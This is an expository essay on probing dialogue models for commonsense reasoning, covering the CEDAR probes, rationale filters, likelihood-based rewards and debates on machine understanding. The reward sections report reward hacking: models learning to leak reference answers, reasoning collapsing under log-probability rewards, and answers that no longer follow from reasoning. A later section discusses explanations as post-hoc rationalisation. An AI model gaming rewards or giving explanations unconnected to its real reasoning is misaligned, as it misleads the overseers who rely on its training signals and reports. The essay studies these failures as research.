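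People judged that about 85 percent of the statements made sense and that about as many were relevant to the dialogue. Around 44 percent were not in ConceptNet, and these were about as good as the rest. But better statements didn't always lead to better replies. When the researchers trained separate models to write the statements and the replies, the share of relevant statements rose to about 90 percent, but the replies' GRADE score fell to 0.722. A system that retrieved its statements from ConceptNet scored lower, at 0.640, although 92 percent of its statements made sense.

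Zhou and colleagues asked people whether the replies used the statements, and the raters judged that 77 percent of the statements appeared in the reply in some way. Replacing the statements with ones from unrelated dialogues significantly lowered the quality of the replies on four measures, so the statements do affect what the model writes.

A model can use a statement in its reply without reasoning from it. In one test dialogue, a hunter sees something moving in the woods and grabs a gun. The model generates the statement "move is related to change" and then the reply "Did you change your mind?" The statement is true and the reply uses it, but the exchange makes no sense. The same model did no better than the original DialoGPT on CEDAR's logical corruptions.

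### Keeping the explanations that predict the reply

Chae and colleagues used the reply's probability to select explanations. They gave ChatGPT a dialogue and the human reply, and had it write ten candidate rationales, each with three question-answer pairs about things like what a speaker wants or feels. They then used Cosmo, a dialogue model with three billion parameters, to compute the reply's probability with and without each rationale. A rationale passed if the probability with it was more than 0.95 times the probability without it.

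That threshold is looser than it looks because Chae and colleagues calculated the probabilities from per-token perplexity. Over a 15-token reply, a ratio of 0.95 per token compounds to 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46, so a rationale could more than halve the probability of the whole reply and still pass. The average ratio was 1.076, with a standard deviation of 0.496.

A second filter checked whether the rationale fitted the dialogue. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish rationales that ChatGPT had based on the whole conversation from ones it had based on only the last turn before the reply. Together, the two filters rejected about 25 percent of the candidates, but only 1.9 percent failed both, so the filters were clearly measuring different things.

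To check each filter, people compared a rationale that had passed it with one that had failed it, in 100 dialogues per filter. The table shows how often they preferred the one that had passed.

| Question put to the judges | Dialogue filter | Likelihood filter |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more consistent with the dialogue? | 71% | 59% |
| Which is more helpful for predicting the reply? | 53% | 74% |

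The likelihood filter is good at finding rationales that help predict the reply, which is what it measures. It is worse at finding rationales that are consistent with the dialogue, and even a consistent rationale may not be the true reason for the reply.

One of the published examples shows that the test can accept a rationale that mostly repeats the reply and reject one that gives a motive. A child thanks her mother for some library books, and the mother replies that she is happy to help find books the child will enjoy. The accepted rationale ends by suggesting that the mother might want to say just that. The rejected one suggests that she wants to encourage a love of reading.

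The instructions to ChatGPT may have encouraged this. ChatGPT had to leave out the reply and pretend not to know it, but also make the last answer closely related to the reply, so it could still paraphrase the reply.

Chae and colleagues then used the remaining 367,000 rationales to train a smaller model, DOCTOR, which writes a rationale from the history alone. This is a stronger safeguard against leaking the reply, because DOCTOR never sees it. DOCTOR may still learn to end its rationales with a guess at what the speaker will say. Such a guess could help a model write a reply even if it explains nothing.

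People found ChatGPT's replies on DailyDialog more natural with DOCTOR's rationales than without them 67 percent of the time, and more specific 58 percent of the time. Consistency and engagement did not differ significantly.

### Choosing one inference or supplying them all

The benefit of adding common sense also depends on how a model uses it. In *Leveraging Explicit Reasoning for Inference Integration in Commonsense-Augmented Dialogue Models*, Finch and Choi (2024) compared two ways of giving GPT-3.5 the same ten inferences about a dialogue, such as what may have caused the last turn or what the speaker wants. In the implicit version, GPT-3.5 received all ten and wrote a reply. In the explicit version, it first chose the most promising inference and then wrote a reply around it.

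Three people judged each pair of replies for 100 dialogues. They rated the explicit version better overall 63.7 percent of the time and also found it more engaging and specific. Its lead on naturalness, 55.3 to 44.7 percent, was not significant.

Choosing the inference separately may not account for the whole difference. After choosing, the explicit version received ten example replies for that type of inference, while the implicit version received one example for each of the ten types. The explicit prompt also told GPT-3.5 to answer any questions from the other speaker first. Because GPT-3.5 chose inferences for being useful, relevant and interesting, the result doesn't show that the chosen inference was true.

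Finch and Choi also tested DOCTOR, and people preferred GPT-3.5 without it 80.7 percent of the time. They suspected that their prompt for the plain model was better than the one Chae and colleagues had written. In a direct comparison, people preferred Finch and Choi's prompt 61.3 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 may also have improved in the meantime. Either way, a rationale that helps Cosmo predict a human reply doesn't necessarily help a stronger model write a good one.

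### Rewarding reasoning by the answer's probability

A filter can only select from what a model already writes, but reinforcement learning can change what the model writes. The model makes several attempts at a problem, each attempt gets a reward, and training makes attempts like the best ones more likely. In mathematics, a program can usually check the final answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. Checking is much harder when an answer can take many forms, so several recent methods reward the model's reasoning according to how probable it makes a reference answer.

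The setup closely resembles the inference probe, with the question x in place of the history, the model's reasoning z in place of the explanation, and the reference answer y in place of the reply. *GeneralThinker* (2026), for example, describes replacing the model's own answer with the reference answer and using the reference answer's log-probability, ln P(y | x, z), as a reward.

Other methods calculate the reward differently, and the choice matters. Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one piece of reasoning and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another:

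| Reward | After the first reasoning | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.006 | 0.032 |
| Log-probability of the whole answer | −5.07 | −3.46 |
| Average of the token probabilities | 0.537 | 0.550 |

The probability of the whole answer is five times as high in the second case, although only one token has changed, and that could be because of a synonym. *RLPR* uses the average for this reason. Its full reward is

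reward = average token probability with z − average token probability without z

with negative values set to zero. Reasoning that makes the answer less probable therefore earns no more than reasoning that has no effect.

A seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with this reward averaged 53.6 percent on seven tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. It averaged 40.9 percent before training and 52.6 percent when trained with a rule-based program that checked its answers. Removing the baseline subtraction lowered the score on TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require theorems, from 55.4 to 52.7 percent.

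*RLPR* checked its reward against human labels of sampled responses as correct or incorrect. On general questions, the probability reward ranked correct responses above incorrect ones more reliably than either a rule-based program or a model trained for the purpose. This shows that the reward tracks correct answers, but the check wasn't designed to show whether the reasoning behind a correct answer was valid.

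Most of these answers are short, whereas a conversational reply is longer free text. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* covers both. On short mathematical answers, a log-probability reward worked about as well as checking the answer. On written proofs, it nearly eliminated the reasoning. A small Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, including formatting. The perplexity of the reference proofs ended at 3.04, the same as when the model was fine-tuned to write the proofs with no reasoning.

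The researchers found that, before training, the reference answer tended to have a lower log-probability after longer reasoning, so the reward initially favoured shorter reasoning. They could stop the reasoning from shrinking, for example by penalising short reasoning, but performance then got worse. If the same happened in dialogue, a model rewarded for making human replies more probable might learn to stop explaining them.

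### When a useful text is not a valid reason

In the house example, "Casey is about to say 'I'm so happy'" would make the reply far more probable than the fact that Casey owns the house and wants to sell it. So might "Casey has just won the lottery", which could explain the happiness but has no basis in the dialogue. A likelihood filter would probably accept both. The tendency to copy can distort the inference probe, and a model can exploit that tendency once it is rewarded for doing so.

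Chance can also make a worthless explanation look useful. Suppose a system generates ten of them, and each changes the reply's log-probability by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05 per token. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For a 15-token reply, that adds 1.54 × 0.05 × 15, or about 1.16, to the log-probability. The best explanation would seem to make the reply about three times as probable, but the effect would disappear when tested on a fresh example.

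During training, leaks are likely to do more harm than random errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, found that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors a model can learn to trigger may make it stop improving or collapse. In one experiment it describes, researchers rigged the reward so that the word "python" could earn credit for a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. The model finished training able to solve 0.6 percent of the problems, compared with 85.6 percent under an accurate reward.

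They also point out that whether something counts as an error depends on the goal. If the goal is valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. For example, two mistakes can cancel out and lead to the right number, and a likelihood reward would count that reasoning as a success.

Some methods also train the model to give the reference answer after whatever reasoning it has just written. If the reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples and the correct answer is 6, the model learns to write "6" anyway, so its answer no longer follows from its reasoning. VeriFree, the method Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, weights this part of the training by P(y | x, z), the probability of the reference answer given the question and the reasoning. That probability should be low after reasoning that points to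 7. The weighting therefore reduces training on reasoning that contradicts the answer, but not on bad reasoning that happens to reach it.

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) treats a large rise in the answer's probability as a warning that the answer may have been given away. One model rewrites a question to help another solve it, and earns a reward if the second model gets the right answer. A judge model measures how much the rewriting lowers the perplexity of the correct answer, and the rewriter loses reward if the drop is too large. The same change can earn a reward in another method. A limit of this kind could also penalise an unusually good explanation.

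Another option is to ask a separate verifier model to predict the answer from the question and the reasoning, as *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes. This can expose reasoning that only the model that wrote it can use, but reasoning that leaks the answer would pass easily.

For dialogue, a stricter check could reuse the two pieces of news from the revised version of CEDAR's test, in which the buyer either turns up or pulls out:

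| Inserted text | Reply it favours if there is a buyer | Reply it favours if the buyer pulls out |
|---|---|---|
| "Casey owns the house and wants to sell it" | "I'm so happy" | "Oh no" |
| "Casey is about to say 'I'm so happy'" | "I'm so happy" | "I'm so happy" |
| "Casey has just won the lottery" | "I'm so happy" | Probably still a cheerful one |

Only the first text interacts with the news as a reason should, so a reward based on both columns would be harder to earn by leaking the reply. A false statement with the right consequences, such as "Casey is the owner's business partner", could still earn the reward. People, or another source of facts about the speakers, would have to rule out such statements.

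## What would a failure, or a pass, show about the model's grasp of common sense?

Zhou and colleagues conclude from their low scores that dialogue models don't understand the common sense behind a sensible reply. Their argument has three premises:

1. A model that understands why a reply makes sense will give it a higher probability after a valid reason than after an incoherent one.
2. The inference probe measures whether the model does this.
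3. The models they tested do not.

If all three premises are true, the conclusion follows. The argument has the same form as "If she had the key, she would have opened the door, and the door is still locked, so she doesn't have the key." That argument is also valid, but its first premise may be false, because she may have the key and be waiting for a friend.

Philosophers' accounts of understanding give the first premise some support. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) explain in *Why We Care About Understanding* that many of these accounts define understanding as a grasp of how facts are connected, especially how some explain others. They also link it to the ability to predict, to explain and to cope with unfamiliar cases. On any such account, someone who understands the house sale should treat a good reason and a bad one differently in some way. But the premise is that the difference will appear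 in the probability of one particular reply, and an ideal reader who had already worked out the reason might barely react to hearing it. A safer premise is that understanding makes a pass more likely.

The second premise depends on CEDAR's sentences, whose flaws could hide a real sensitivity to reasons. The third fits BlenderBot and BART-large, but DialoGPT showed a weak sensitivity. A model that scores 0.5 may still respond to the explanations, since they might change the reply's probability a great deal but in the wrong direction as often as the right one. The average size of ΔNLL, ignoring its sign, would distinguish that model from one that doesn't respond at all.

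With the first premise weakened, a failure is evidence against understanding but not proof. Suppose we initially think there is a 50 percent chance that a model understands, and that a model with understanding would pass 70 percent of the time. Bayes' theorem then gives these results, depending on how easily a model could pass without understanding:

| Chance of passing without understanding | Probability of understanding after a pass | Probability of understanding after a failure |
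|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.38 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the effect of shortcuts. If shortcuts often let models pass without understanding, a pass is poor evidence that a model understands, and a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

### Four conclusions from one low score

A low score could lead someone to any of four conclusions, listed here from weakest to strongest:

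| Conclusion about the model | What it means in the house example | Evidence needed beyond the probe |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't respond to this written explanation | "I found a buyer" and "I am in a house" have the same effect on the happy reply | Scores for paraphrases and for no explanation |
| It doesn't use such reasons when replying | Its reply is the same whether the second friend owns the house or rents it | Replies to conversations that differ in the relevant fact |
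| It lacks the common sense | It hasn't learned that sellers welcome buyers | Failures on several other tests of the same fact, in formats it can handle |
| It lacks understanding altogether | It doesn't grasp what any of the sentences mean | Failures across many subjects and a defensible account of understanding, or an argument that no such model could understand |

Each conclusion can be true even if the ones below it are false. CEDAR's stiffly worded explanation might not change a model's reply, while an earlier complaint about the landlord from the second friend would. Or a model might correctly complete a sentence about why people hire estate agents, yet reply "I'm so happy" only because the words "lucky day" came up. A model with no knowledge of property could still understand why people apologise.

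Zhou and colleagues' wording fits more than one of these conclusions. In their abstract, they write that models fail to capture the logical relations between explanations and responses, which is close to what they measured. In their introduction, they write that models fail to understand the common sense behind proper responses, a claim about knowledge that would need evidence from other kinds of test.

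The April 2021 version of the CEDAR paper includes the caveat that the models may follow a reasoning scheme of their own, different from the human one. It cites earlier research in which models answered questions with the help of knowledge that people didn't find obviously useful. Such a model might reliably predict that the seller will be happy, using a method in which nothing corresponds to CEDAR's explanation.

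Queloz and Beckmann give a reason to expect this. They argue that human understanding takes the form of short, simple principles partly because people have to demonstrate it to others and teach it. A system trained only to predict doesn't have to do either, so it may develop what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complex for people to follow. Each CEDAR explanation is a single sentence of the kind one person might offer another, and a model with opaque understanding might not benefit from it. This argument is philosophical, not experimental, and it applies less clearly to current chat models, which developers also train to explain things to people.

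### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

One well-known argument that a model lacks understanding altogether doesn't depend on any test score. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on linguistic form, such as text, can't learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, so understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Because intents concern things outside language, they argue, text alone doesn't contain enough information to learn that relation.

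"Climbing towards NLU" argues that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, and illustrates this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict one person's replies to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It can handle everyday chat. When the remaining islander describes a new coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because similar messages used to get that reply. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with objects.

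Zhou and colleagues cite Bender and Koller's paper as a reason to suspect that dialogue models don't really understand communication, but CEDAR's results neither confirm nor refute its argument. Bender and Koller allow that the octopus in their thought experiment could manage small talk, which is mostly social, and CEDAR consists largely of everyday conversation. The octopus might well learn that people selling a house sound pleased about a buyer. It could then pass the inference probe without understanding anything in Bender and Koller's sense, so they could maintain their position even if DialoGPT had scored 1.0.

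The two papers also use different ideas of understanding. Bender and Koller are concerned with what a speaker intends by saying "I'm so happy", which might be to share good news with a friend, while CEDAR's explanations concern what made the speaker happy.

The argument doesn't directly apply to many current chatbots. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some aspects of meaning from text paired with photographs, or from datasets that label how two sentences are related, and many current chatbots have had training of this kind. The bear example is also dated. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 for help with a bear and some sticks in 2019, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots can give sensible advice, so a failure of that kind no longer distinguishes them from people.

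*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that these models have a functional understanding in limited areas, because they can generalise, learn from examples in a prompt and reason in several steps. It rejects the claims that they think like humans and that they understand nothing. They lack the body, continual learning and stable internal state that it associates with human-like understanding. The paper recommends asking which tasks a model performs reliably. By that standard, a low CEDAR score is evidence against a model's grasp of the reasons behind everyday replies, but weak evidence about its understanding of other things.

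### Competence without performance

A model may also have an ability that a test doesn't reveal. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (what a system knows or can do in principle) from performance (what it does on a particular occasion). *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines, using examples from research on infants and animals.

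Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. They stare longer at a puppet show when an object floats without support, apparently because it surprises them. But a fairer test doesn't always reveal an ability. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't learn to talk, which might be due to the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which is better evidence of a real limit than the failure to talk.

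Firestone gives a similar example for machines. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all nine performed at or near chance. On one problem that people learned from six examples, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million examples. The images were simple, and people and machines chose between the same two answers, so there were few explanations for the failure other than an inability to judge sameness.

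CEDAR falls somewhere between these cases. Zhou and colleagues tried to make the test fairer by including a model already trained to use extra knowledge and by fine-tuning others, much as Nim's teachers switched to signing. Neither step produced a clear understanding of logic, which makes the failure more informative. But they kept the stiff wording, which remains an obvious alternative explanation for the failure.

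The comparison with people was also uneven, because people could compare two explanations side by side. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe how much such differences can matter. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models matched or outperformed people.

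### Does measuring probabilities make the test fair?

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether incidental difficulties hurt weaker models more. They gave 13 models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, easier and harder versions of the same tasks. For grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct (harder) or compared the probabilities it assigned to them (easier). They used the same contrast for predicting the last word of a passage. For number patterns and trick questions, the model had to write an answer in the harder version, but only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives in the easier one.

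Models generally did better on the easier versions, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. This relationship with size was statistically significant for three of the four tasks, all except the trick questions. A model tested at ten stages of its training also showed abilities earlier on the easier versions.

CEDAR's models were small, but they didn't have to interpret a question about which explanation was better, so that difficulty can't account for their low scores. CEDAR measures probabilities, which is Hu and Frank's easier method for language tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that a model unable to answer a question in the required format may still show the relevant ability in its probabilities.

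DialoGPT, BlenderBot and the two BART models had to combine an oddly worded sentence with a conversation. Hu and Frank found that such demands hide more ability in smaller models, but all four models were less than half the size of the smallest one in that study. If the trend continues below a billion parameters, the awkward wording could have hidden more of their ability than it would in a larger model.

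Limited computation can also hide an ability, even when researchers measure probabilities. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can process its input repeatedly before producing a word. In one test sentence, someone who puts glow sticks in jars to make lamps needs larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of processing, the model gave "jars" a higher probability than the correct answer, "glow sticks". After more rounds, it gave "glow sticks" the higher probability. Its training hadn't changed, so testing it after only a few rounds would have underestimated its ability.

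Defenders of a model could keep inventing excuses like these, so there has to be some limit. Millière and Rathkopf count a difficulty as incidental only if it lowers performance and isn't part of the ability in question. Rewriting CEDAR's explanations in ordinary English would test the first condition. If accuracy rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the original wording had been lowering it, and if accuracy stayed at 0.6, the wording would no longer be much of an excuse.

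Whether the second condition is met depends on the conclusion being drawn. A model may know that sellers welcome buyers and still find it hard to combine a stated reason with a conversation, so this difficulty could explain a failure without a lack of common sense. But combining the two is very close to what we mean by using a reason when replying, so the same difficulty is no objection to concluding that the model can't do that.

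### What would a pass show?

A high score needs the same care, because word association, memorisation and patterns learned in fine-tuning can all help a model succeed without understanding why a reply makes sense.

Newer models may have memorised the public dialogues during training, and the effect on the test depends on what they memorised. If a model has memorised only the conversation, the human reply may already be so probable that a valid explanation can hardly raise its probability further, which could produce a false failure. A jumbled explanation might also disrupt the model's recall more than a valid one does, which would produce a false pass. If the training data also paired the dialogues with their valid explanations, the model could identify those explanations from memory, which would help it most on the attribution probe.

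In the extreme case, a system could store an answer to every possible input and look each one up. Philosophers call this imaginary machine Blockhead, after Ned Block, who described it in 1981. New dialogues and paraphrased explanations would guard against memorisation and test whether the ability is robust. Robustness matters because, as Queloz and Beckmann argue, people use the idea of understanding to identify who will cope when conditions change. A model that passed with the owner but failed with the tenant would not have shown that it can cope with such changes.

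Even a genuine pass on the inference probe shows only that the model can use a reason once someone has stated it. In a real conversation, speakers leave the reason out and the model has to supply it. Researchers could test whether it does this by leaving out the explanation and changing an earlier fact, such as whether the second friend owns the house, then checking whether the reply's probability changes appropriately.

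Rejecting a pass only because a model reached it in an unfamiliar way would be a mistake, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. They argue that competence depends on whether a method is general and flexible, so a model that has learned a general procedure for addition can be competent at it even if people add differently. Memorising a table of sums isn't enough, because the table can't handle new ones.

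Theory-of-mind tasks test whether someone can keep track of what other people think. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) attributes models' success on one such task to general mechanisms for detecting divergence. A model might similarly pass CEDAR with a general method for noticing when two statements don't fit together. It would still need to know that a tenant has less reason than a seller to welcome a buyer, even if it used no special faculty for understanding speakers.

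### When the two probes disagree

The inference and attribution probes rank the models differently on logical corruptions. DialoGPT came first of five models on the inference probe but third on the attribution probe, behind BlenderBot and the knowledge-grounded model, which had both been at chance on the inference probe. If both probes measured the same underlying grasp of common sense, we would expect roughly the same order, so at least one must be measuring something else. The models' different reactions to negated wording explain much of the change in order.

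A model that passes the inference probe but fails the attribution probe may be able to use a reason even if it is unlikely to state it in the probe's words. Similarly, a fluent speaker may use a grammatical rule correctly without being able to explain it. But the failure may have a simpler cause, the wording of the explanation, as may be the case with DialoGPT's results for negated explanations. Researchers should rule this out first.

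The reverse result would be more worrying for anyone who relies on a model's explanations. A model could give the correct explanation when asked "Why?", even though the same explanation had no effect on its reply. In the April version, Zhou and colleagues called the attribution probe "post-hoc rationalization", which fits this case well. The probe scores don't distinguish between two possible causes. The model may have learned what people usually say about such replies, without that reason playing any part in producing its own reply. Or it may have worked out the reason before anyone stated it, so the explanation added nothing.

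### Looking inside the model

Evidence from inside a model could help separate these possibilities. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something in the input. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and reached its highest levels only when the bridge was present.

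This kind of correlation doesn't show that the model uses the feature, so researchers also changed the feature's strength. When they set it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature was therefore affecting what the model wrote.

For the house example, a similar experiment would go as follows:

1. Collect conversations in which the second friend is the seller or a tenant, sometimes stated outright and sometimes only implied.
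2. Look for a feature that distinguishes sellers from tenants across different wordings, and check it on new conversations.
3. Weaken the seller feature in the original dialogue, with no explanation inserted, and measure the probability of "happy".
4. Replace it with the tenant feature, and check whether "worried" becomes more probable.
5. Make changes of the same size to unrelated features, to see whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.

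If "happy" became less probable only when researchers changed the feature for the unstated fact, that would be good evidence that the model uses such facts in its replies, even if it had failed CEDAR because the explanation told it nothing new. If the feature existed but changing it had no effect, the model might have the information without using it here. A pass on the inference probe would be much less impressive if the model failed once researchers disabled a mechanism that copies recent words.

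Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find a feature inside a model that contributes little to its behaviour, and may read human ideas into it. Finding no feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact, because the model may represent it in a form that the method can't detect.

Beckmann and Queloz add that the same model contains both sophisticated and crude mechanisms. A model might work out who owns the house in one conversation and rely on the words "lucky day" in another. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment on many dialogues to learn how often the model uses the reason, and then compare the results with its probe scores on those dialogues.
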